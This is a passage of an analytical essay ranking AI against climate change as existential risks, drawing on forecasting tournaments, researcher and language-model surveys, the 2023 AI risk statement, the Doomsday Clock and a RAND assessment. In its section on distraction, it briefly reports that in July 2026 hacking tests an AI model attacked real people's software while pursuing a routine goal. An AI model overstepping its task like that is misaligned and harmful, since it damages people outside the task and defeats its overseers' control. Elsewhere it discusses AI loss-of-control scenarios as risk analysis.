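Cremer and Kemp are right that the ordinary format hides this, but they do not show how large the hidden part is, which must be known to rank the threats. A chain with many links can also break at any of them, because countries hold grain reserves, reopen trade or stay at peace. Ilan Kelman, who studies disasters, pointed out in another letter about *Climate Endgame* that researchers had decades of relevant work to draw on. Kemp, Xu and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Kelman*.

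### Halstead's report and the chance of recovery

The most detailed case for a low ranking is John Halstead's *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report that began as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead built several models of the risk that climate change would directly cause extinction and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time. That is a hundredth of Ord's figure, which covers only a century but also includes catastrophes short of extinction.

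Part of Halstead's argument was that mammals flourished about 50 million years ago, when the Earth was more than 10 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. He also expected better farming to raise harvests more than warming would reduce them, so most people would still become richer. He considered war between great powers the most serious indirect risk, but thought other causes of such a war mattered more than climate change.

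The comparison with the past is limited because those mammals did not depend on wheat or coastal cities, and their climate had changed slowly. Kemp and colleagues point out that the worst IPCC scenarios would undo 50 million years of cooling in two centuries, and that climate change played a part in all five great mass extinctions. Still, the warm period is good evidence against the claim that a planet 10 °C hotter could not support large animals, and a ranking by the chance of extinction depends heavily on whether that claim is true.

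A ranking of existential risks depends more on whether people could rebuild after a collapse than on how many would die. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but Europe kept its towns, universities and most of its states. MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even from far heavier losses, since survivors would have books, tools and improved crops. But he worries that they might have too little accessible coal to industrialise again, a problem Bostrom raised in 2002. Burning coal now reduces that supply as well as warming the planet.

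*Climate Endgame* treats losing the ability to recover from a collapse as a separate danger. Large farming societies arose in the unusually stable climate of the past 12,000 years, and survivors of a nuclear war might have to rebuild without it. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, one that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. They offer no evidence on how often it would make a collapse permanent. The historical evidence supports Halstead and MacAskill, but it comes only from regional disasters, after which survivors could still trade with the rest of the world.

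### Bill Gates's memo

The same disagreement reached a much larger audience on 28 October 2025, when Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo addressed to that year's UN climate conference. Gates, who has put billions of dollars into clean energy, wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would not wipe out humanity. He expected 2 to 3 °C of warming by 2100 and thought people could still live and thrive in most places. He wanted governments and donors to judge their efforts more by human welfare, especially in poor countries, and less by temperature.

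Several climate scientists objected to Gates's memo. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania said that Gates had it backwards, because nothing threatens poor countries more than the climate crisis. Katharine Hayhoe has long argued that climate change makes both health and poverty worse, so it isn't a separate cause competing with them. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton feared that opponents of climate policy would misuse the memo. Kristie Ebi, who co-wrote *Climate Endgame*, agreed with Gates that the talks should focus on health and well-being, but thought he assumed that clean technology would spread faster while everything else stayed the same.

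None of these objections depends on believing that warming will kill everyone. Gates denied that climate change ranks near the top of extinction threats, while his critics mostly argued that it belongs near the top of public priorities. He and Mann could both be right about their own rankings, though they would still disagree about how to spend the money.

### Facts and counting rules

Some of the dispute is about facts. Researchers can learn more about how clouds behave in a hotter world, whether harvests will fail together, and how societies have coped with earlier shocks. The rest is about what a list should count, and no measurement can settle that. The next table shows how much the counting rule matters when everyone agrees on the facts. It uses these invented figures for the coming century:

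- Warming has a 30% chance of passing 3 °C.
- If it does, there is a 5% chance that a quarter of humanity dies as a result.
- One such disaster in a hundred leads to a permanent collapse, and one permanent collapse in ten leaves no survivors.
- Warming also adds 0.3 percentage points to the existential risk from war, disease and AI.

| What the list counts | Figure for climate change |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 1.5% |
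| Existential catastrophe, including the added risk from other threats | 0.315% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by climate change itself | 0.015% |
| Extinction caused by climate change itself | 0.0015% |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% for AI would put AI first under every rule. Someone who puts AI at 0.1% and expects an AI disaster to be all or nothing would rank climate change above AI under the first two rules and below it under the other two.

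## Surveys and forecasting tournaments as tests of the ranking

Ord, Halstead and most other people who ranked these threats relied on their own judgement. Since 2022, researchers have asked much larger groups similar questions, and most recently they have asked language models. The questions have covered AI far more often than climate change, which limits how well the answers can test the ranking.

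### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, study how to improve predictions. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with them, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024):

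1. Each participant made forecasts alone and wrote down the reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

Participants wrote more than five million words. The organisers paid prizes for the comments and explanations that team-mates found most useful.

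Paying for accuracy was harder, because a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could not be paid. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, since feedback is slow and good short-range substitutes are hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and they earned more the more accurate those predictions were.

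The best scorers gave low probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100, with a median of 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which is a weakness in the method because they may simply know one another's opinions well.

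### First for extinction, second for catastrophe

The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, "experts" means experts on that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
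| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | About 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar hazards, for which there is a long record, but their estimates for AI differed by a factor of about eight. This makes it unlikely that experts give higher numbers for everything.

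Both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. But superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, about twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, so their ranking of the two threats depends on the death toll being forecast. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI is only five times their figure for extinction from nuclear war. Hadshar's claim that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks is therefore only partly true.

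The disagreement matters to anyone using the numbers. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological disasters, but does not assume it is right. According to Rodriguez, Clancy's conclusions about whether science does more good than harm depended heavily on which group he believed.

### No extinction figure for climate change

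Hadshar's table of extinction forecasts has rows for AI, nuclear war, disease and non-human causes, but none for climate change. Karger did mention climate change when he listed the risks covered by the main questions. The institute's notice of the results, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, names only nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, and a reader asked in a comment where man-made warming would rank. The climate questions the organisers describe are about temperature, the price of hydrogen, carbon capture, and solar and wind power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog commentary on the results, the two groups largely agreed about how much the planet would warm.

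The missing figure cannot be found by subtracting the superforecasters' medians for the four listed causes, which total about 0.47%, from their 1% median for all causes. Medians need not add up, as the 2008 conference survey showed, and the remainder of 0.53%, which is more than their figure for AI, would also have to cover causes that nobody had thought of.

Borrowing a climate figure from elsewhere does not give a sound comparison either. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is about four times Ord's figure for climate change and 380 times Halstead's, but neither man was estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. The tournament supports ranking AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction, but it did not compare AI with climate change.

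The definition of a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years would also have suited a climate question poorly. It fits a war or a pandemic much better than a century of failed harvests. Astral Codex Ten notes that even the Black Death might not count, because its deaths were spread over decades.

### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger thinks even this change may have had causes other than the discussion, such as the news that summer, and he saw little convergence on most other questions.

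Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially when no result could soon prove them wrong. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The format probably made matters worse. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, complained that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. He could not get colleagues who dismissed recent AI progress as hype to look at it closely, and he noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Some exchanges made no progress. Karger remembers an expert who relied on Ord's figures and a superforecaster who answered that these were just one philosopher's opinion. Many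 participants also dropped out, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters according to a reader of the institute's announcement.

More time and a narrower subject did little to reduce the disagreement. In a follow-up project, 22 people who were either sceptical or concerned about AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question for the institute. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Karger believes that by the end they understood each other's arguments. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

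The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human ability in most economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when the harm would come, so they would rank AI very differently on a list of threats for this century, but perhaps not on a list with no time limit.

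### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. The organisers reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

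| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four mistakes are probably related, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed about 0.01 million. People who expect slow progress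 in AI and fast progress in clean technology will tend to underrate both threats.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. This is a reason for caution about using track records to judge extinction forecasts, since someone who always predicts "no extinction" will have a perfect record unless extinction happens.

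Among participants, the organisers found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI therefore give little reason to favour the experts' view of extinction.

One reason may be that the speed of progress is only one part of the argument. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the main table because only some participants answered. So expecting faster progress would still leave the superforecasters' estimate well below the experts'. The rest of the difference comes from later steps in the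 argument, such as whether the machines would have dangerous goals and whether people could stop them.

### Asking the people who build AI

The largest survey of AI researchers had many more participants but took each of them much less time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports answers collected in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Respondents received different versions of the extinction question. The most general version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

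The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five hypothetical answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have the same median and mean as the real ones. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay the same even if the highest answers were higher still. The middle 90% of the real answers ran from 0% to 70%, so neither figure represents a consensus.

Wording made a large difference. Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome overall, yet its median was 10%, twice that of the broader question. Naming a particular cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. The researchers' forecasts of progress were just as sensitive to wording. They gave machines an even chance of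 outperforming people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116.

The institute found a far larger effect among members of the public who answered some of the tournament's questions. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to one in 30 million. Several people seem to have picked the lowest number offered, whatever it was. Karger's team had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, whose answers may be steadier because they are more used to probabilities.

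Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited took part. If all the others had answered 1%, the median for the whole profession would have been 1% instead of 5%. Nobody knows how they would have answered, since worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, or they may have been too busy. The respondents were also experts in building AI systems, which does not make them experts in forecasting or in how species go extinct.

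Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such different answers. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 replied. Their opinions formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

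The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the reasoning behind Bostrom's pi machine, or knew only the term. Field concludes that better explanations might narrow the disagreement. But the cause could equally run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. Months of explanation in the tournament also changed few minds, which is another reason to doubt Field's conclusion.

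### Extinction or disempowerment

Grace and colleagues combined two outcomes in one question, and they set no deadline in the general version. Each choice can only raise the figure for AI. The first choice also affects the comparison with climate change, as one invented respondent shows. She holds these beliefs about the coming century:

- There is a 0.5% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity.
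- One such takeover in a hundred leaves no survivors, so the chance of extinction from AI is 0.005%.
- There is a 0.1% chance that climate change permanently ruins civilisation.
- One such collapse in ten leaves no survivors, so the chance of extinction from climate change is 0.01%.

| What the list compares | AI | Climate change | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 0.005% | 0.01% | Climate change, by a factor of 2 |
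| Extinction or permanent loss short of it | 0.5% | 0.1% | AI, by a factor of 5 |
| The broad figure for AI, the narrow one for climate change | 0.5% | 0.01% | AI, by a factor of 50 |

The first two comparisons are both fair, although they give opposite results. The third is an easy mistake to make, because the best-known survey figure for AI includes disempowerment, while many climate estimates cover only deaths. This mistake matters less for someone who accepts the researchers' median of 5%. With the same 0.01% for climate change, AI would rank first on a list of extinction risks unless fewer than one AI disaster in 500 killed everyone.

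### 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' general question, word for word. On 6 November 2026 he ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

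Combining many opinions works when their errors are independent, because errors in different directions then cancel out. Language models have learned from much the same text, including published surveys and probably Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, and their makers adjust them in similar ways. They are therefore likely to share errors. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair among *n* estimates has errors with correlation *r*, the average of them all is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 241 models, it gives:

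| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Kauk did not measure this correlation, and nobody can while the true risk is unknown. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and he concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Counting the models' answers alongside the survey of researchers would partly count the same opinions twice.

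Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models simply repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the top of the range the models gave. Kauk considers whether capable models have some knowledge of what they can do, but says his results don't show this. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change.

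Human experts can share errors too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader of the announcement quotes. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members have long worried about AI. The experts may therefore agree partly because they have read the same books.

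### How good are the methods?

Beard and colleagues graded the methods people use to estimate such risks. They looked at how well each method uses the evidence and deals with uncertainty, how useful its results are, and how easily a small research group can apply it.

| Method | Use of evidence | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models based on past events | Low | Low | Low | High |
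| Established scientific models, adapted to extreme cases | High | High | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Averaged expert opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

The grades reflect a difference in how the two threats were estimated. Every source on AI in the review by Beard and colleagues relied at least partly on opinion, whereas researchers had adapted established climate models to estimate the chance of catastrophic warming. But those models predict temperatures and don't show whether civilisation would end. Beard and colleagues note that an earlier climate estimate by Halstead presented plenty of evidence and then a subjective conclusion, with no definite method connecting them. The last step in estimating the chance of extinction is a matter of judgement for both threats, although the climate estimate starts from stronger evidence.

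Analogies can't replace a record of past events, because the estimate of risk depends largely on the choice of analogy. Many superforecasters compared AI with earlier technologies that had disappointed their enthusiasts, which suggests a low risk, while the more worried experts in Field's survey compared future AI to a new species, which suggests a high risk.

Averaging forecasts helps with ordinary questions. In the 2025 check, the tournament's median forecasts were clearly more accurate than the typical participant's, but no better than extending current trends. Another method is to give more weight to people who do well on questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues doubted that this could work for unprecedented disasters, but thought that success in predicting AI milestones might be some guide to long-range judgement. So far, the check's results don't support that idea.

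More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including how much global temperature has risen and whether Bostrom has declared that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts gave a 9% chance that he would make that declaration by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

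## The 2023 statement on AI risk and the lists governments use

Campaigners and governments have to decide which disasters to work on, and unlike forecasters, they often list threats without giving probabilities. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a very short list of this kind, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement names pandemics and nuclear war as other risks on the same scale but does not mention climate change.

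David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposed the statement. In testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca, he recalled that extinction had been taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. The statement was a single sentence, which gave researchers little to disagree with. More than 350 people signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Martin Rees and Toby Ord also signed.

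Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, explained the statement's comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He said that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He chose pandemics because the public had not been thinking about them before COVID-19, which showed the value of preparing early.

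He did not explain why climate change was missing. It would have suited neither point well, since most people had already heard of it and governments were falling short of their promises to deal with it. But the statement gives pandemics and nuclear war only as examples, so leaving out climate change does not imply that it matters less. Some signatories had spent their careers on climate change, including the campaigner Bill McKibben and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Bill Gates, who later wrote that climate change would not wipe out humanity, also signed.

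Signing also did not commit anyone to a probability. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had signed although he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, one worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he was surprised by the headlines about extinction.

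His reading is easier to understand because the sentence compares an outcome, extinction from AI, with two events that humanity would probably survive, pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign it whether they saw a 1% chance of extinction from AI and a 30% chance of nuclear war, or the reverse. The signatures show that many prominent people wanted more work on AI risk, but not where any of them would have put it on Ord's table.

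### Hinton's comparison

Earlier that month, just after leaving Google so that he could speak freely, Hinton had said that AI might be a more urgent threat to humanity than climate change. Reuters reported the 5 May interview in *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change* (2023).

Hinton's main reason for thinking AI might be the more urgent threat was that its remedy is less clear. He said it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because things will eventually be all right if people stop burning carbon. With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do", a remark quoted in the headline of Daniel (2023), *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat...*. He was also alarmed by the speed of progress. A few days earlier, he had suggested comparing current AI with AI five years before and projecting the same change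 forwards. PetaPixel's *Expert Says AI May Pose More Urgent Threat Than Climate Change* (2023) also quotes his caveat that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk too.

Neither reason depends on AI being more likely than climate change to kill everyone. Fast progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, whatever the probability of extinction. The lack of a known remedy is a good reason to pay for research, but it could equally be a reason to spend the next billion dollars on climate change, which has a remedy that works.

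Hinton's contrast is also slightly oversimplified. It is simple to recommend that countries stop burning carbon, but very hard to get nearly two hundred of them to do it. AI has an equally simple remedy, not building the dangerous systems, and it is hard for much the same reason. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, sent a week after the statement, describes both as collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each country or company gains by letting the others go first. AI, however, lacks a safe way of going ahead comparable to replacing coal with solar power.

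### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the statement objected that it would draw attention away from harm AI was already doing. AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema feared that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military use of AI.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two AI researchers, published a fuller version of the objection on the day the statement appeared. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that catastrophic climate change, which the statement did not mention, had very likely begun, and that the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argued that the signatories who ran AI companies should shut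 down their data centres if they thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, harms such as growing inequality should come first.

Lazar and his co-authors also thought that people using AI to attack others were a more immediate danger than AI acting alone. They thought the industry leaders who signed the statement stood to gain power from the rules they were proposing.

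The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a danger is years away but needs work now because the work will take years. Lazar and colleagues assumed that a rogue AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, in which case there would be little to work on. That was easier to believe in May 2023 than after the hacking tests of July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software while pursuing a routine goal. Their point about people misusing AI is still as strong as it was, and it is compatible with a list that treats AI as one threat that could lead to disaster in several ways.

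Whether extinction talk actually distracts anyone is a question for experiment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote down their hypotheses and methods in advance, so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards.
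2. They showed participants news headlines. Some people saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others saw headlines about its present effects on society, and others saw headlines about its benefits.
3. They asked participants how worried they were about various dangers of AI.

Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

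These results are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever they read about last. But people can report worrying about two things in a survey without giving anything up, whereas a regulator who hires staff to study rogue AI may have to leave a post in consumer protection empty. The experiments tested only the public, one of the three groups named in *Noema*, and only for a few minutes.

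Hoes and Gilardi asked about the dangers of AI and did not measure concern about climate change, so their result may not apply to it. Reading about one danger of AI could easily bring others to mind, which would help keep the immediate harms from being neglected, but it gives no one a reason to think about climate change. The same is true of policy. The organisers of the statement argued in their newsletter that different AI risks share solutions, such as making developers legally liable for harm and letting humans override a system's decisions. These measures might reduce both bias and the risk of extinction, but they would not reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

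### What the public worries about

Making people worry about extinction also doesn't necessarily get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement on AI. They blame the wish to avoid thinking about death, the difficulty of grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any link to people's own lives. When they tested messages on the public, warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health did better. They work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they were mainly looking for messages that work. Their finding is little evidence of which danger is greater, but it suggests that public concern depends on how close a threat feels, which would favour concern about climate change where people have already lived through floods.

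Separate polls about AI and climate change can't show which threat people consider worse. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. If another poll found the same share for climate change, at least 22% of people would have to believe both, since the shares add up to 122%, and as many as 61% could. To compare the threats, pollsters have to ask the same people about both in the same words, and specify whether they mean extinction, a damaged civilisation or harm to the respondent.

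### Eighty-five seconds to midnight

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* started its Doomsday Clock with only nuclear war in mind. Climate change became one of its reasons for setting the clock in 2007, when it moved the hands from seven to five minutes before midnight. The *Bulletin* added AI more gradually during the second half of the 2010s, as one of several new technologies.

A board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies now sets the Clock each year. On 27 January 2026 it moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been. It explained the decision in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

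| Threat | What the board reported in 2026 | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide at 150% of its pre-industrial level; record sea level; over 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe for the third time in four years; a US government hostile to renewable energy | Incentives from Congress for a rapid cut in fossil fuel use |
| AI | Unreliable language models in critical processes; military use by the United States, Russia and China; disinformation; help in designing new pathogens | Talks on military AI, above all in the control of nuclear weapons; cooperation against AI-designed pathogens |

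The board treated climate change as a disaster already under way and did not claim that it could cause human extinction. Its account of AI did not mention a superintelligence that escapes control, like Bostrom's pi machine. The board used its gravest language for mirror life, bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in nature, which might evade the normal controls on growth and spread through every ecosystem. It called this a potentially existential threat to all life on Earth.

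Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, asked Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, whether the Clock gives too little weight to misaligned AI. They also debated whether climate change is an existential threat. Both questions are harder to settle because the board uses "existential risks" loosely, for everything on its list. The *Bulletin* describes the Clock as an indicator of vulnerability to "global catastrophe caused by man-made technologies", and climate change fits that description even if it could never end humanity. The Clock is less useful to readers concerned with extinction, who may fairly complain that it omits the kind of AI disaster most likely to cause it.

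The Clock cannot rank the threats because it combines them all into a single time. Nobody outside the board can tell how many of the four seconds lost in 2026 were due to the climate and how many to AI. The board may be right that the world is in more danger than a year earlier, but "85 seconds" is not a probability and cannot be converted into one like Ord's 1 in 6.

The board blames the worsening outlook for every threat on competition between great powers and the decline of cooperation, a shared cause that lists of separate threats tend to leave out. It says that the rise of autocracy is not an existential threat in itself but makes the others harder to reverse, so autocracy is a risk factor. It also suspects that AI is a risk factor for climate change, because a flood of false information would undermine the public discussion that climate policy needs. Hendrycks similarly said in Fox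 News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event* that part of the extinction risk from AI came from a race to build systems that nobody fully understood or could control.

### A list required by law

In the United States, both threats are on a list because Congress asked for one. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, defines "existential risk" to cover only human extinction. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The departments gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for Homeland Security, and RAND (2024) published the result.

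RAND assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. AI comes first because the list is alphabetical. The choice of threats was not a finding, since Congress had already given nearly the same examples in the act, though it referred broadly to emerging technologies and RAND concentrated on AI.

The act calls for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It specifies "rapid and severe" climate change, so both estimates concern the same event, which avoids the ambiguity of the Guardian's 2005 list.

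RAND concluded that the total risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade, largely because of what people do. It described AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, though it also considered the possibility that people might lose control of their future to machines. RAND thus described an influence in the opposite direction from Ord, who had treated climate change as a risk factor for an AI disaster. In 2025, RAND studied the narrower question of whether a hostile AI could kill everyone.

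The 30-year period affects the comparison because warming builds up slowly. Rees saw little risk of a climate catastrophe before 2050, and this assessment covers only the period up to the mid-2050s. The next table shows the effect with invented figures in which the two threats are equally dangerous over a century but one arrives sooner.

| | Risk over 100 years | Share of that risk in the first 30 years | Risk over 30 years |
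|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |

AI appears ten times as dangerous as climate change only because the list covers just 30 years. That period suits an emergency agency that has to plan shelters and food supplies, but it is too short for judging climate change, because carbon dioxide released this year will still be warming the planet centuries from now. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong had used a much longer period for climate change, 200 years.

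### Why the likeliest threat may not come first

Lazar and colleagues, Hinton and the *Bulletin*'s board were all arguing about where the next hour of work or the next dollar should go. Ranking the risks by probability is a good way to decide this only if effort reduces every risk equally well, which it never does. Parson made the same objection to Posner's calculations.

How much others already spend makes a large difference, because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements. In an example with invented figures, AI is ten times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe.

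| | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe this century | 1% | 0.1% |
| Yearly spending to prevent it | $1 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Effect of doubling the spending | Cuts the risk by a tenth | Cuts the risk by half |
| Reduction in percentage points | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average reduction per extra $1 billion a year | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

Climate spending is more effective here in one sense, since doubling it removes half the risk from climate change. But an extra billion dollars a year does 2,000 times as much good when spent on AI, even though the AI risk is only ten times as probable. If the probabilities were reversed, with climate change at 1% and AI at 0.1%, the extra billion would still do 20 times as much good when spent on AI.

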